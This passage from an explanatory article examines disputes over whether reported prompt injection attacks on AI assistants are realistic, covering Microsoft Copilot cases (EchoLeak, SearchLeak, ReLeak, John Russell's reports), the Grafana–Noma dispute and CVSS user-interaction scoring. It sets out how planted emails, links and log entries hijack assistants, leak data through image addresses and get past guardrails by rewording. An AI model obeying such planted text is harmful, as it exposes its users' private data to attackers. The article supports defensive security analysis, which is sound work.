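# Disputes over whether reported prompt injection attacks on AI products are realistic

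## What an injection report claims and what a vendor can dispute

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker puts text in material the model will process, and the model follows that text as an instruction. In the indirect form, which most of the disputes concern, the attacker puts the text in an email, calendar entry, shared document or web page rather than typing it into the product, and an assistant later fetches it on someone else's behalf.

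According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the company Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, and the developer Simon Willison named it that September. In June 2025, Willison listed seventeen cases in commercial products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). Vendors rarely deny that a model can follow planted instructions, but they dispute whether a demonstrated attack could happen to a real customer, and whether the product would be at fault if it did.

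### How planted text becomes a loss

A language model receives everything, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any email the assistant fetches, as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent the older attack completely by using queries that pass the submitted text in a form the database can never execute. David C sees no equivalent for language models and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

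Vendors can lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to rank the developer's words above fetched text, marking fetched text as data, and running filters that look for attacks. In Anthropic's own tests of its browser agent, attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8, a model of May 2026, in 31.5% of attempts without the extra safeguards and in 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. An attacker can still succeed by trying many times, since email is free to send. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 200 attempts would give the attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a vendor may notice the failures, so this figure is only illustrative. Repeated attempts are why Willison distrusts filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks.

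In a typical report, an attacker emails the victim a message containing hidden text. Days later the victim asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, and the assistant includes that message in the model's input. The model follows instructions in the hidden text. It looks up something private, such as a login code in another email, and writes it into the address of an image in its answer. The application loads the image automatically, which sends the code to the attacker's server. Security people call this transfer of private data to the attacker exfiltration. The victim only made an everyday request and didn't know the hidden text was there.

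Willison reduces the chain to three conditions that a product either meets or does not: access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and some way of communicating with the outside. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (2025), the bug hunter Joseph Thacker goes further, arguing that the injection is usually only the delivery mechanism. He estimates that in around 95% of cases, the actual flaw is what the application then lets the model do. The fix therefore depends on how the assistant leaks data, for example restricting images if it leaks through an image, or requiring confirmation before sending if it leaks by mail.

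Not every attack needs the full chain. Thacker makes an exception for an assistant that reads security logs and raises alerts, because planted text that makes it ignore a real intrusion does harm even if no data leaves. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security said during the Infosecurity Europe conference that research had already shown attacks working with only two of Willison's conditions present (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

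### From private report to publication

A researcher who gets such a chain to run has a proof of concept, a demonstration under conditions the researcher chose. The researcher then usually reports it privately to the vendor, often through a bounty programme that pays for valid findings. However, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of the 264 AI vendors it examined had no public channel for reports.

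Where a channel exists, the vendor's staff triage the report. They try to reproduce the attack and compare it with the company's threat model, which states the attackers and conditions the product is meant to withstand. They also check whether the attack crosses a security boundary, such as the one between two users' data, because vendors accept such a crossing as a vulnerability almost without argument. Triage staff have reasons to work quickly. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, describes a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people who use language models to find flaws. Haste can also cause mistakes. Thacker complains that programme managers see the words "prompt injection" on two reports and close one as a duplicate, though the bugs and their fixes differ. He acknowledges that he has a financial stake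 in the issue.

The vendor then fixes the problem or refuses the report. Vendors tend to refuse for a few standard reasons, and Piao and colleagues found the most common ones in the published policies. Eight vendors excluded AI reports that showed too little impact, and seven excluded behaviour they regarded as expected. After a fix, the vendor may publish a CVE, a public identifier for a recognised vulnerability, and the researcher publishes the details. The researcher often publishes even if the vendor refuses the report.

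In 2025, Microsoft accepted an injection report from the security firm Zenity. Zenity had built a replica of a showcase agent that the consultancy McKinsey made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, emailed it planted text, and received customer records in reply. Microsoft fixed the problem in late April and Zenity published its findings on 7 July, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, at first rejected two reports of escapes from its sandbox, saying that misuse of connected tool servers was outside its threat model. It later reopened the reports and issued fixes. Both flaws now have CVEs with scores above 9.

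Reported attacks do not automatically receive a CVE. The security company Adversa AI found no CVE for seven of the ten attacks in its August 2026 list, *Top 10 zero-click attacks against AI agents*. One of the seven was a laboratory study that did not involve a shipped product. In the others, the vendor had either patched quietly or declined. A vendor can change an assistant that runs on its own servers without customers installing anything. This removes much of the practical need for an identifier, but it also leaves outsiders with little to cite.

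What counts as a fix is also disputed. Willison observes that vendors mostly close off the ways to send data out, so that an AI product that obeys an injected instruction still cannot leak the data. Blocking only the wording a researcher used is a much weaker fix. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), a post on Michael Bargury's blog mbgsec, argues that another wording will turn up, often the same day. It concludes that researchers should share successful injections openly, as they share malware samples, and keep private disclosure for flaws in an agent's architecture. On this view, vendors can say that a single prompt is not a vulnerability, but they cannot then claim to have fixed a vulnerability by blocking that prompt.

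### Four rebuttals and their answers

A vendor may object that the attack needs the user's cooperation. Suppose it works only if the victim opens a stranger's file in the assistant and approves an outgoing message. The researcher can reply that reading strangers' files and mail is ordinary use, and is what people buy the assistant for. That reply is strong for opening the file but weaker for approving the message. Approval is a decision if the user read a clear warning, but hardly one if the prompt was vague and appears forty times a day. The dispute therefore depends largely on what the screen showed, and a careful report will include it.

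A vendor may also call the setup unusual because the attack needs a mailbox, a customer database and a mail-sending tool all connected to one assistant, and few customers have that. Researchers reply that such access is often the default. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, normally draws on the user's email. Adversa AI, which sells protection, scored 100 agents in production use and reports that 98% combined private data, untrusted content and outbound actions. That figure doesn't show that the agents could be exploited, since an agent can have all three and still require confirmation before planted text can trigger an outbound action. Zenity's replica of a showcase agent is good evidence that customers build such agents, but poor evidence about the live agent, which may have had checks that the replica lacked.

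The third rebuttal is that the attack is only social engineering, meaning the ordinary deception of a person. For example, planted text may make the assistant display a false support number, but the victim still has to call it. Researchers reply that the deception appears in the assistant's own answer, where the user has less reason to suspect a stranger, and that it may last. A persistent injection stays in the assistant's stored memory and affects later conversations, so one lapse can keep harming the victim long after the planted text is gone. These replies are weak if the false number appears once and the vendor could prevent it only by solving deception in general. They are much stronger if the assistant itself takes the harmful action, because then no person has been deceived.

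Finally, vendors say that nobody has exploited the flaw in the wild, meaning against real targets by real attackers. If a researcher empties a test mailbox and the vendor finds no other victim, how much that shows depends on the logs. Adversa AI notes that some attacks on ChatGPT ran entirely inside OpenAI's cloud, so the customer's own systems recorded nothing. Microsoft's customers can read records of Copilot's activity, but Office 365 IT Pros says one bad transaction is very hard to find among them. The vendor can see more of a service it hosts than outsiders can, so its denial deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot check it.

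A lack of attacks in a product's first year is weak evidence of how common they will be later. David C recalls that attackers' use of SQL injection peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites but before most site owners had dealt with the risk.

### "Zero-click" and the severity score

The term "zero-click" comes from spyware. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, explained it in an analysis of an iPhone exploit from the Israeli company NSO Group. A one-click attack requires the target to follow a link, while a zero-click attack works silently in the background without any interaction, and the only defence is not to use the device.

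AI security firms use "zero-click" more loosely. Adversa AI calls an attack zero-click if the victim takes no action outside their normal workflow, so asking the assistant a routine question does not count as a click. By that definition EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is zero-click although the user had to ask Copilot something. NHIMG's industry glossary first defines a zero-click exploit as one that needs no human to click, approve or interact beforehand, but its expanded definition mentions only the missing approval. NHIMG says the term is still evolving across vendors. Adversa AI's list of zero-click attacks also includes one on coding tools, although the desktop version of the attack starts when the developer accepts a prompt to trust a folder. Only the automated version, which runs on a build server, needs no click.

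Both sides can appeal to the original sense of "zero-click". NSO's customers could attack an iPhone whenever they chose, while an attacker who plants an email must wait for the user to ask a question. But the victim has the same defence in both cases, which is to stop using the product. Readers who see "zero-click" in a headline should check what the user did, because they can't tell from the label.

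CVSS, the standard severity score from 0 to 10, has a field for exactly this. FIRST, the US non-profit that owns the standard, gave version 3.1 two values for user interaction: None, and Required, which applies when a user must take some action before the attack can work. On a plain reading, asking for a summary is such an action, and Required lowers the score. But the same value covers a user who disables a protection, so version 3.1 cannot distinguish the innocent from the reckless. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) splits it:

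| User interaction in version 4.0 | What the user does | Example from AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | An agent processes incoming mail by itself |
| Passive | Limited, involuntary interaction, with no protection overridden | Asking for a summary of an inbox that holds planted text |
| Active | Specific, conscious steps, or overriding a protection | Accepting a security warning before the attack can proceed |

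The examples apply FIRST's definitions, which do not mention assistants. Passive fits ordinary use well. FIRST's own example of it is a person visiting a website that someone has altered to show malicious content.

Even outside AI, a flaw's severity score can conflict with how the attack is described. FORCEDENTRY, the NSO exploit that Beer and Groß analyzed, was a zero-click attack, but the CVSS version 3 rating of the flaw behind it marks user interaction as Required. The scorer probably considered only the faulty file-reading code, where somebody has to open a file.

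CVSS is also relevant to the other rebuttals. If an attack needs a particular configuration, FIRST tells the scorer to assume that configuration, so an unusual setup does not reduce the base score. Flaws that depend on social engineering still get scores. Evidence of exploitation is covered by a separate group of metrics, which can lower the final score but does not change the base score. These rules don't constrain a vendor that rejects a report, because CVSS scores a flaw only after someone has agreed that it is a vulnerability. The organisation that maintains the product also usually supplies the base metrics.

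### What each side stands to gain

Many of the researchers work for companies that sell defences. Adversa AI's list of ten attacks, for example, ends its advice by recommending the firm's own monitoring platform. Independent bug hunters want bounties and reputation, and reporting a critical flaw in a famous product earns more of both than reporting a moderate one. Vendors sell assistants whose appeal comes from the same access to mail and files that makes an injection harmful. They also triage the reports, write the threat model and hold the logs. Adversa AI may be self-interested, but it reasonably objects that the companies drawing the line between a vulnerability and intended behaviour sell products with the behaviour in dispute.

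Tony Redmond, who writes about running Microsoft 365 and has no product at stake, discussed the Zenity report at Office 365 IT Pros. He admits he is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because he has seen too many that hype a finding to make a company look more expert. He took this one seriously because Microsoft's security team had. That is a sensible rule for an outsider, since vendors have reason to play down flaws, so it means more when they accept a report. The rule doesn't help when a vendor rejects a report, because vendors may reject valid reports they don't like as well as worthless ones.

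## Microsoft Copilot: one published rule and three different outcomes

A vendor's acceptance of a report is a reason to trust the report only if the vendor decides consistently. Outsiders can check whether Microsoft does, because it publishes its criteria. Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* describes how the Microsoft Security Response Center, which receives outside reports, grades flaws in AI products.

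A prompt injection is rated Critical, the top grade, if it lets an attacker, without any user interaction, exfiltrate another user's data or take privileged actions in that user's name. If the user has to do something, such as "one or more clicks", the same injection is rated Important, one grade lower. A separate row covers attackers who can only influence what the model writes. Extracting the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, does not count as a vulnerability.

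Microsoft keeps considerable discretion over how it classifies reports. It describes the criteria as guidelines, also considers how easy an attack is to carry out, and reserves the right to classify anything the tables don't cover. Microsoft does not define user interaction. A click clearly counts, but it is unclear from the tables whether asking Copilot a question does.

The criteria have also changed since Microsoft introduced them in 2023. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* listed prompt extraction as a vulnerability type whose severity depended on how confidential the prompt was. Microsoft also preferred the term "command injection", because it considered adding text to a prompt harmless until the text substantially changes what the model does. Its advisories still use that term. Attacks that affect only the attacker were out of scope, as they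 are now, and Microsoft asked researchers to send such findings to the product teams as ordinary bugs.

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that can read a user's email, files, chats and calendar. Copilot Personal is the consumer version.

### EchoLeak: a zero-click attack that waited for a question

Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, spent about three months reverse engineering Microsoft 365 Copilot. In January 2025 its researchers found that a single email could make the assistant leak its user's data, and they reported the flaw to Microsoft under the name EchoLeak. In the Fortune article *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) attributes this account to Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss.

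As in similar attacks, the attacker hid instructions in an email, and Copilot leaked data after the user asked an everyday question. This worked because Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mail and files for relevant passages, which could include the attacker's email. *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for catching such emails and got around its filter for removing links. The paper's full title calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the product was on sale, although the attackers were researchers.

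Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. According to Gruss, it tried a fix in April and then found further problems in May. He called five months very long for a flaw like this, and said it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about a new kind of vulnerability. Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Customers did not need to install anything.

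Microsoft did not dispute the finding. It thanked Aim for reporting the issue "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted", and told Fortune that no customers had been affected. Three days after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no exploitation, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). This is consistent with Microsoft's statement but adds little support, because CISA probably had only public reports to go on. Microsoft hosts the mailboxes and could have searched them for similar emails, but it did not explain in its statement how it had checked.

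Statistical forecasts of attacks don't help with a hosted product. EPSS, a model that estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, put EchoLeak at about 7% in November 2026, even though Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers eighteen months earlier.

The weakest part of the report was its "zero-click" label. Gruss compared EchoLeak to zero-click attacks on phones, and Fortune's article explained that Copilot scans email "in the background", which suggests that the victim did nothing. But the attack could not start until the user asked Copilot a question, and the attacker's email had to resemble that question closely enough for Copilot to retrieve it. According to a report reposted on Techwormom, Aim solved this by breaking a long email into passages on many subjects or by sending several emails. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the attack did not rely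 on "specific user behavior", which is accurate because the user had to ask a question, but many everyday questions would work.

Other researchers did count the user's question as interaction. In January 2026 the security firm Varonis described its own Copilot attack as "fundamentally different" from EchoLeak because it required no prompts from the user. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, republished that account. Varonis had an interest in drawing the contrast because it made the new attack look more serious, but the contrast was accurate.

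Microsoft sided with Aim, giving EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 and marking user interaction as None. On a plain reading of CVSS 3.1, however, the user's question counts as interaction. Changing only that entry to Required lowers the score to 8.2, which moves EchoLeak from Critical to High.

There is still a good case for Microsoft's choice. Someone who asks Copilot about last quarter's sales is not making a decision that a warning could improve, and a rating of Required would have grouped this user with reckless ones. Microsoft also had no commercial reason to give its own product the higher severity score. Its choice is therefore decent evidence that its staff saw the question as ordinary use and did not think the attack was less realistic for needing it.

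Aim presented the flaw as new, but Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two views are compatible, because Aim's claim was about how little the victim had to do, while Willison described how the data got out.

### John Russell's four reports: no boundary crossed

In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell publicly described four problems in Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. On its blog, the IT company TecnetOne lists them as direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed the system prompt (apparently counted as two problems), a way around Copilot's limits on file uploads, and running commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

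The blog HackingPassion reports that Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". According to TecnetOne, Microsoft said the behaviours crossed no defined security boundary, had no impact beyond the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorised data or extra privileges. Russell replied that Anthropic's assistant Claude refused the same inputs that Copilot accepted. He took this as proof that the fault lay in Microsoft's checks and was not a limitation shared by all language models.

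The direct injection is the easiest to judge. A user who talks Copilot into revealing its system prompt learns Microsoft's instructions and nothing about any other customer. Microsoft's criteria and bounty terms both explicitly exclude this. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, does not treat exposure of the prompt as a vulnerability in itself, but sees a real risk if the prompt contains sensitive data, enforces security rules or helps someone bypass controls. Russell would have needed to show that Copilot's prompt did one of these things, and the public summaries of his reports mention no such finding. Microsoft has changed its policy since 2023 and once listed prompt extraction as a vulnerability type, which slightly helps his case, but even then the severity depended on what the prompt contained.

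The indirect injection is harder to dismiss. Its instructions come from a document that a stranger may have written, so the affected user need not be the attacker, and it is less reassuring that the impact stayed within that user's own session. TecnetOne mentions another expert's example, in which hidden text in a Word document made Copilot behave erratically and crash. Someone could use such a document to disrupt another person's work. However, leaking the system prompt this way shows it to the user, not the attacker. The finding therefore belongs with attacks that merely influence the output. It would move up to Important or Critical only if the attacker also found private data and a way to send it out, as Aim's researchers had.

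Russell got around the upload limits by converting a forbidden type of file into plain text, uploading the text and reconstructing the file inside the session. A user who does this bypasses a rule in their own session with their own file. That would be a security problem if the rule protected someone, for instance if files of that type could damage Microsoft's service or an employer relied on the rule to keep certain material out of Copilot. TecnetOne reports that this finding drew the most attention of the four, perhaps because the limit looks like a security control. Whether it is one depends on why Microsoft introduced it, which isn't clear from the word "restriction".

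Running commands in the Linux environment is similar, because the environment is isolated so that code can run there without reaching anything else. Russell's commands would have crossed a boundary if they had affected another customer or Microsoft's wider systems, but by all accounts they stayed inside. In August 2026, *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) reported that the security group Rubrik Zero Labs had used a single Word document to break out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud. This does not make Russell's finding a vulnerability, but it does show that the environment deserved scrutiny.

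Russell's comparison with Claude responds to an argument that Microsoft does not seem to have relied on. Some outside experts argued that Copilot's behaviour simply reflects the difficulty language models have in separating instructions from data. If another assistant refuses the same inputs, that argument is somewhat weaker for those inputs, though Claude might respond differently to other wording. But Microsoft's stated reason was that nobody else was harmed, and a competitor's stricter checks have no bearing on that. Russell could be right that Microsoft's checks were poor without having found a vulnerability under Microsoft's rule.

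The rejections therefore follow from the published criteria, with some doubt about the indirect injection. But attackers build serious attacks out of weaknesses that each look minor, and a weakness that Microsoft rejects because it harms nobody by itself may still be there when someone finds the others. Most minor weaknesses probably never become part of an attack, though, and a team that receives many reports cannot treat every weakness as if it will. Microsoft's 2023 suggestion to report them as ordinary bugs is a reasonable compromise if the product teams act on those reports.

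### Reprompt and SearchLeak: one click

Around a week after Russell went public, Microsoft patched a Copilot flaw that it did accept. Varonis had reported the attack, called Reprompt, in August 2025. It worked against Copilot Personal, and the victim only had to click one link to the real Copilot service. Text in the link's address became an instruction to the assistant. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details from the Copilot chat history, and the attack kept running after the user closed the chat.

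In January, Varonis wrote that an attack on Copilot did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. In June 2026, it published an attack that worked against them and began in the same way. Taler (2026) writes in *SearchLeak* that Varonis was surprised the technique worked in Copilot Enterprise Search, which was supposed to have additional guardrails. Varonis had also reported another set of Copilot flaws, CoSnitch, to Microsoft in December 2025 (TechRadar, *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*).

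SearchLeak combined three weaknesses. Copilot treated the search text in a link as instructions, so clicking the link made it search the victim's mailbox. Copilot then put the result in the address of an image, which the browser requested while the answer was still appearing, before Microsoft's safeguard neutralised it. Microsoft allowed images only from trusted sites, but these included Bing, whose image search would fetch an address the attacker chose, with the stolen text in it. Taler observes that each weakness might seem manageable alone, and that the attack fails if any one is missing. The image and Bing problems are old types of web flaw, and a researcher who had found only one of them might have struggled to present it as serious.

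Taler's published example extracts the title of one email, which is enough to steal a login code if the title contains one. Varonis's longer list, which includes salary information, acquisition plans and earnings reports, describes what Copilot could search with the victim's permissions. The list is a fair description of the risk, but not a record of what the demonstration extracted. An attacker would also have to steal and use a login code before it expires. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* says codes are often valid for several minutes.

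Nobody disputed that the attack was realistic. People are often advised to check where a link leads before clicking, but this one led to Microsoft. Taler advises users to be wary of Microsoft 365 links with long, encoded queries, but few office workers could do that reliably. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no exploitation. The severity of such a one-click attack remained unsettled, as Microsoft's rating differed from the one in the US government's vulnerability database.

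### The sum behind 6.5 and 7.5

Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rated SearchLeak Critical and gave it a CVSS score of 6.5. Four days later the National Vulnerability Database, which the US standards institute NIST runs, published a score of 7.5. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) remarked that the scores "ran lower and disagreed", while The Next Web wrongly reported that both bodies had given 6.5. The change log in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), on the tracking site CVEFeed, shows that the two assessments differ on only one of eight metrics, user interaction, which Microsoft entered as Required and NIST as None.

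Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw's base score has two parts, for how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it does. The ease of exploitation is a product:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U

The 8.22 is a scaling constant. The next three numbers represent an attack over a network (0.85), low complexity (0.77) and no need for an account or privileges (0.85). U is 0.85 if the attack needs no user interaction and 0.62 if it does. The other factors multiply to about 4.573, so exploitability is about 3.887 with NIST's value of U and 2.835 with Microsoft's.

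The damage is the same in both versions. Both mark the loss of confidentiality as High, and neither finds any effect on the integrity or availability of data. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the formula multiplies 6.42 by 0.56, the value for a High loss of confidentiality, which gives about 3.595. The two parts are then added, and the result is always rounded up to the next tenth:

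| | Exploitability | Impact | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST: no interaction | 3.887 | 3.595 | 7.482 | 7.5 (High) |
| Microsoft: interaction required | 2.835 | 3.595 | 6.430 | 6.5 (Medium) |

The scores differ only because Microsoft judged that the attack required user interaction and NIST did not. Microsoft was right, because SearchLeak did nothing until the victim clicked. NIST probably had too little information. It added its entries on 8 June, a week before Varonis published the details, and the only source it attached was Microsoft's advisory. That advisory describes the flaw in one sentence, which mentions an unauthorised attacker and a network but no click. NIST had also given the same eight entries and the same score of 7.5 to EchoLeak, whose official description is almost identical. NIST could see that Microsoft had entered "Required", but its analysts make their own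 assessment.

The error matters for anyone who ranks flaws by the database's score. NIST scores EchoLeak and SearchLeak as equally severe, although EchoLeak begins with an email and an ordinary question, while SearchLeak requires the victim to follow the attacker's link. CISA's triage did distinguish between them, judging that attackers could automate EchoLeak and, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824*, that they could not automate SearchLeak.

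Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and SearchLeak 6.5, and user interaction explains only part of the gap. If Microsoft had otherwise scored SearchLeak as it did EchoLeak, the click would have lowered the score to 8.2. The remaining 1.7 points come from two other entries. Microsoft decided that EchoLeak's damage reached beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could alter some data, but that neither was true of SearchLeak. The reason for the different treatment is not obvious, because both attacks searched material that Copilot could read with the victim's permissions and sent the findings to an outside server. Such a large difference between one company's scores for two similar leaks is a reason not to treat CVSS scores as measurements.

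### Why Microsoft graded a one-click attack Critical

Under Microsoft's severity table, SearchLeak should have been rated Important because it exposed another user's data and needed one click, which is the table's example of user interaction. Microsoft rated it higher and gave no reason in its advisory.

One possible reason is that Microsoft also weighs how easy an attack is. SearchLeak was easy to carry out because the attacker needed no account, the link passed the usual filters, and one click was enough. Microsoft may also have applied its older severity criteria. The 2023 announcement describes the AI criteria as an addition to the existing severity classification, and two of SearchLeak's three weaknesses were conventional web flaws that the older criteria could cover.

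Microsoft's publication policy suggests another explanation. Cloud companies used to say nothing about flaws that they could fix without their customers' help. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to issue CVEs for "critical cloud service vulnerabilities" even when customers didn't need to act. The SearchLeak advisory links to that promise and states that the CVE exists for transparency. If a Critical rating gets a cloud flaw published, staff who want to publish a flaw have a reason to rate it Critical, and the public will mostly see cloud flaws with that rating.

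Two other Copilot flaws give some support to this. The Singapore security firm STAR Labs catalogues Microsoft's advisories, and its March 2026 entries *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) and *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) show that Microsoft marked user interaction as Required for both.

| Copilot flaw | User interaction, according to Microsoft | Microsoft's CVSS score | Microsoft's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | None | 9.3 | Critical |
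| CVE-2026-26133 | Required | 7.1 | Important |
| SearchLeak | Required | 6.5 | Critical |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Required | 5.3 | Critical |

The grades conflict with the scores. CVE-2026-24299 has the lowest score of the four because Microsoft considered the attack complex as well as dependent on the user, yet it received the top grade. Ease of exploitation can't explain that grade, but the publication policy could, as could some fact about the flaw that Microsoft did not disclose.

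The policy explanation could still hold even though Microsoft published CVE-2026-26133 with the grade Important. The flaw may have involved software on customers' own devices, which the policy on cloud flaws does not cover. Microsoft rated exploitation of it "less likely", a forecast it normally makes to help customers decide how urgently to install an update, and gave no such rating to CVE-2026-24299 or SearchLeak. This inference is a guess from a small sample, but the same pattern appears outside the main Copilot product. STAR Labs also lists June 2026 flaws in Microsoft Graph, the service that connects Microsoft's business data, and in Microsoft Copilot that Microsoft graded Critical with scores of 6.5.

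Whatever the reason, a "Critical" rating in a Microsoft advisory does not prove that an attack needed no user interaction. Here Microsoft rated the attack more severely than its own published criteria support, which favours the researcher.

Some press reports turned the grade into a number. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* stated that Microsoft had rated SearchLeak "10/10 critical", but the advisory gives no such score. The number probably comes from Varonis's statement that Microsoft gave the flaw "a max severity rating of critical", meaning the top grade on Microsoft's scale. SearchLeak could not have scored 10 under CVSS 3.1, because it requires user interaction and such flaws can reach 9.6 at most. The same headline urged readers to "patch now", although Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and customers could do nothing themselves.

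Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) did better. It gave both scores, explained that they differed in how they rated user interaction, and attributed the word "critical" to Varonis, although Microsoft had also used it in its own advisory.

### ReLeak: the same question again

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs, the research group of a network security company, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email containing hidden instructions. The data got out through an image address in one attack, a link to a saved file in another, and code that Copilot ran in the third. The third attack worked despite a documented block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft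 patched the three attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knew of no exploitation in the wild.

Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that the same team had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier and now complained that "too little progress has been made". The complaint is fair about the entry point, because a stranger could still give Copilot instructions by email eighteen months after Microsoft finished its EchoLeak patch. Microsoft was also still blocking the routes by which data could leave one at a time.

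The coverage repeated the earlier confusion about what the victim did. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) has a headline that refers to a "campaign" to steal data from victims, which readers could easily mistake for a criminal operation. AIAIAI.FYI warns businesses that one email can reach confidential data "without any employee action", but in its own step-by-step explanation, the email reaches the model only when an employee makes a request to Copilot.

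## Grafana and Noma: how much the user had to do

Noma Security and Grafana Labs disagreed about what the victim had to do, whereas in the Copilot cases the companies broadly agreed on that and only the rating was in doubt. On 7 April 2026 Noma, which sells security software for AI systems, published an attack on Grafana called GrafanaGhost, which it said needed "zero user interaction". Grafana Labs replied that the user would have had to push Grafana's assistant into carrying out the attack after the assistant had warned of the danger.

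Grafana is an open-source program that companies use to monitor their systems. It collects measurements and logs (software's records of events) from many sources and shows them on dashboards. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GrafanaGhost’ vulnerability allowed for silent data exfiltration through AI workflows* (2026), large companies use it to track infrastructure, applications and business data, so one installation may hold financial figures and customer records alongside reports of server faults. Grafana Labs maintains the program, sells a hosted version called Grafana Cloud, and offers an AI assistant that answers questions about the data.

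### From a log entry to an image request

An attacker can get text into a company's logs without sending anyone a message. Web servers commonly record the address of every page a visitor requests, even pages that don't exist, so the attacker can put the text in the address. Noma's attack began with a crafted web address, according to CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, and the text reached the AI through Grafana's logs. The attacker needed no login and did not have to persuade anyone to follow a link. SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* reports Noma's claim that an attacker could "fake the path of any company using Grafana" by guessing how the company's data was organised, which would let the attacker choose the target.

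Accounts differ on where the attacker's instructions can enter. Underhill (2026), in *GrafanaGhost Flaw Allows Silent Data Exfiltration*, adds dashboard inputs and other stored fields to log entries, while daily.dev, a news aggregator for developers, mentions attacker-controlled web pages. The difference affects how realistic the attack is. An engineer who asks the assistant about a fault will expose it to log entries as part of routine work, whereas a stranger might need an account to fill in a dashboard field. Grafana Labs' reply refers to instructions in logs, so both Grafana Labs and Noma seem to have had that version in mind.

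As in EchoLeak, the user's browser would have sent the data to the attacker's server in the address of an image it requested. CyberScoop lists three protections that should have stopped this but "failed when approached in sequence".

Grafana's own image check ran in the browser and was meant to refuse images from other companies' servers by looking at how the address began. Noma found a form of address that the check treated as a file on Grafana's own server but the browser treated as a server elsewhere. This is a conventional programming mistake, and it would have been one even in a product without AI.

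At first, the model's guardrails led it to refuse the instructions the researchers planted. The researchers then studied how it handled different kinds of input until they found wording that made it treat the same request as legitimate.

CyberScoop's remaining item, the "content security controls", is the hardest to assess. A content security policy is a list a website gives the browser of the servers from which a page may load things. The browser checks the list against the server it is about to contact, so an address that fooled Grafana's check should not have got past a policy that allowed images only from known servers. Either the installation Noma attacked had no such limit on images, or Noma used another method that the press did not describe. Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* says that attackers can get around these policies by targeting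 how the AI processes information, but that doesn't explain why a browser would contact a server that isn't on its list.

### What each company said the user did

Noma said that, by chaining these weaknesses, it had "achieved automatic data exfiltration with zero user interaction". Reports based on Noma's account differed on whether the user had to do anything. SecurityWeek quoted this claim but also wrote that the attacker strikes "when a user interacts with an entry log". Hackread reported that the attack starts as soon as the system processes the planted instruction, while daily.dev reported that it starts when the user does something normal, such as browsing logs.

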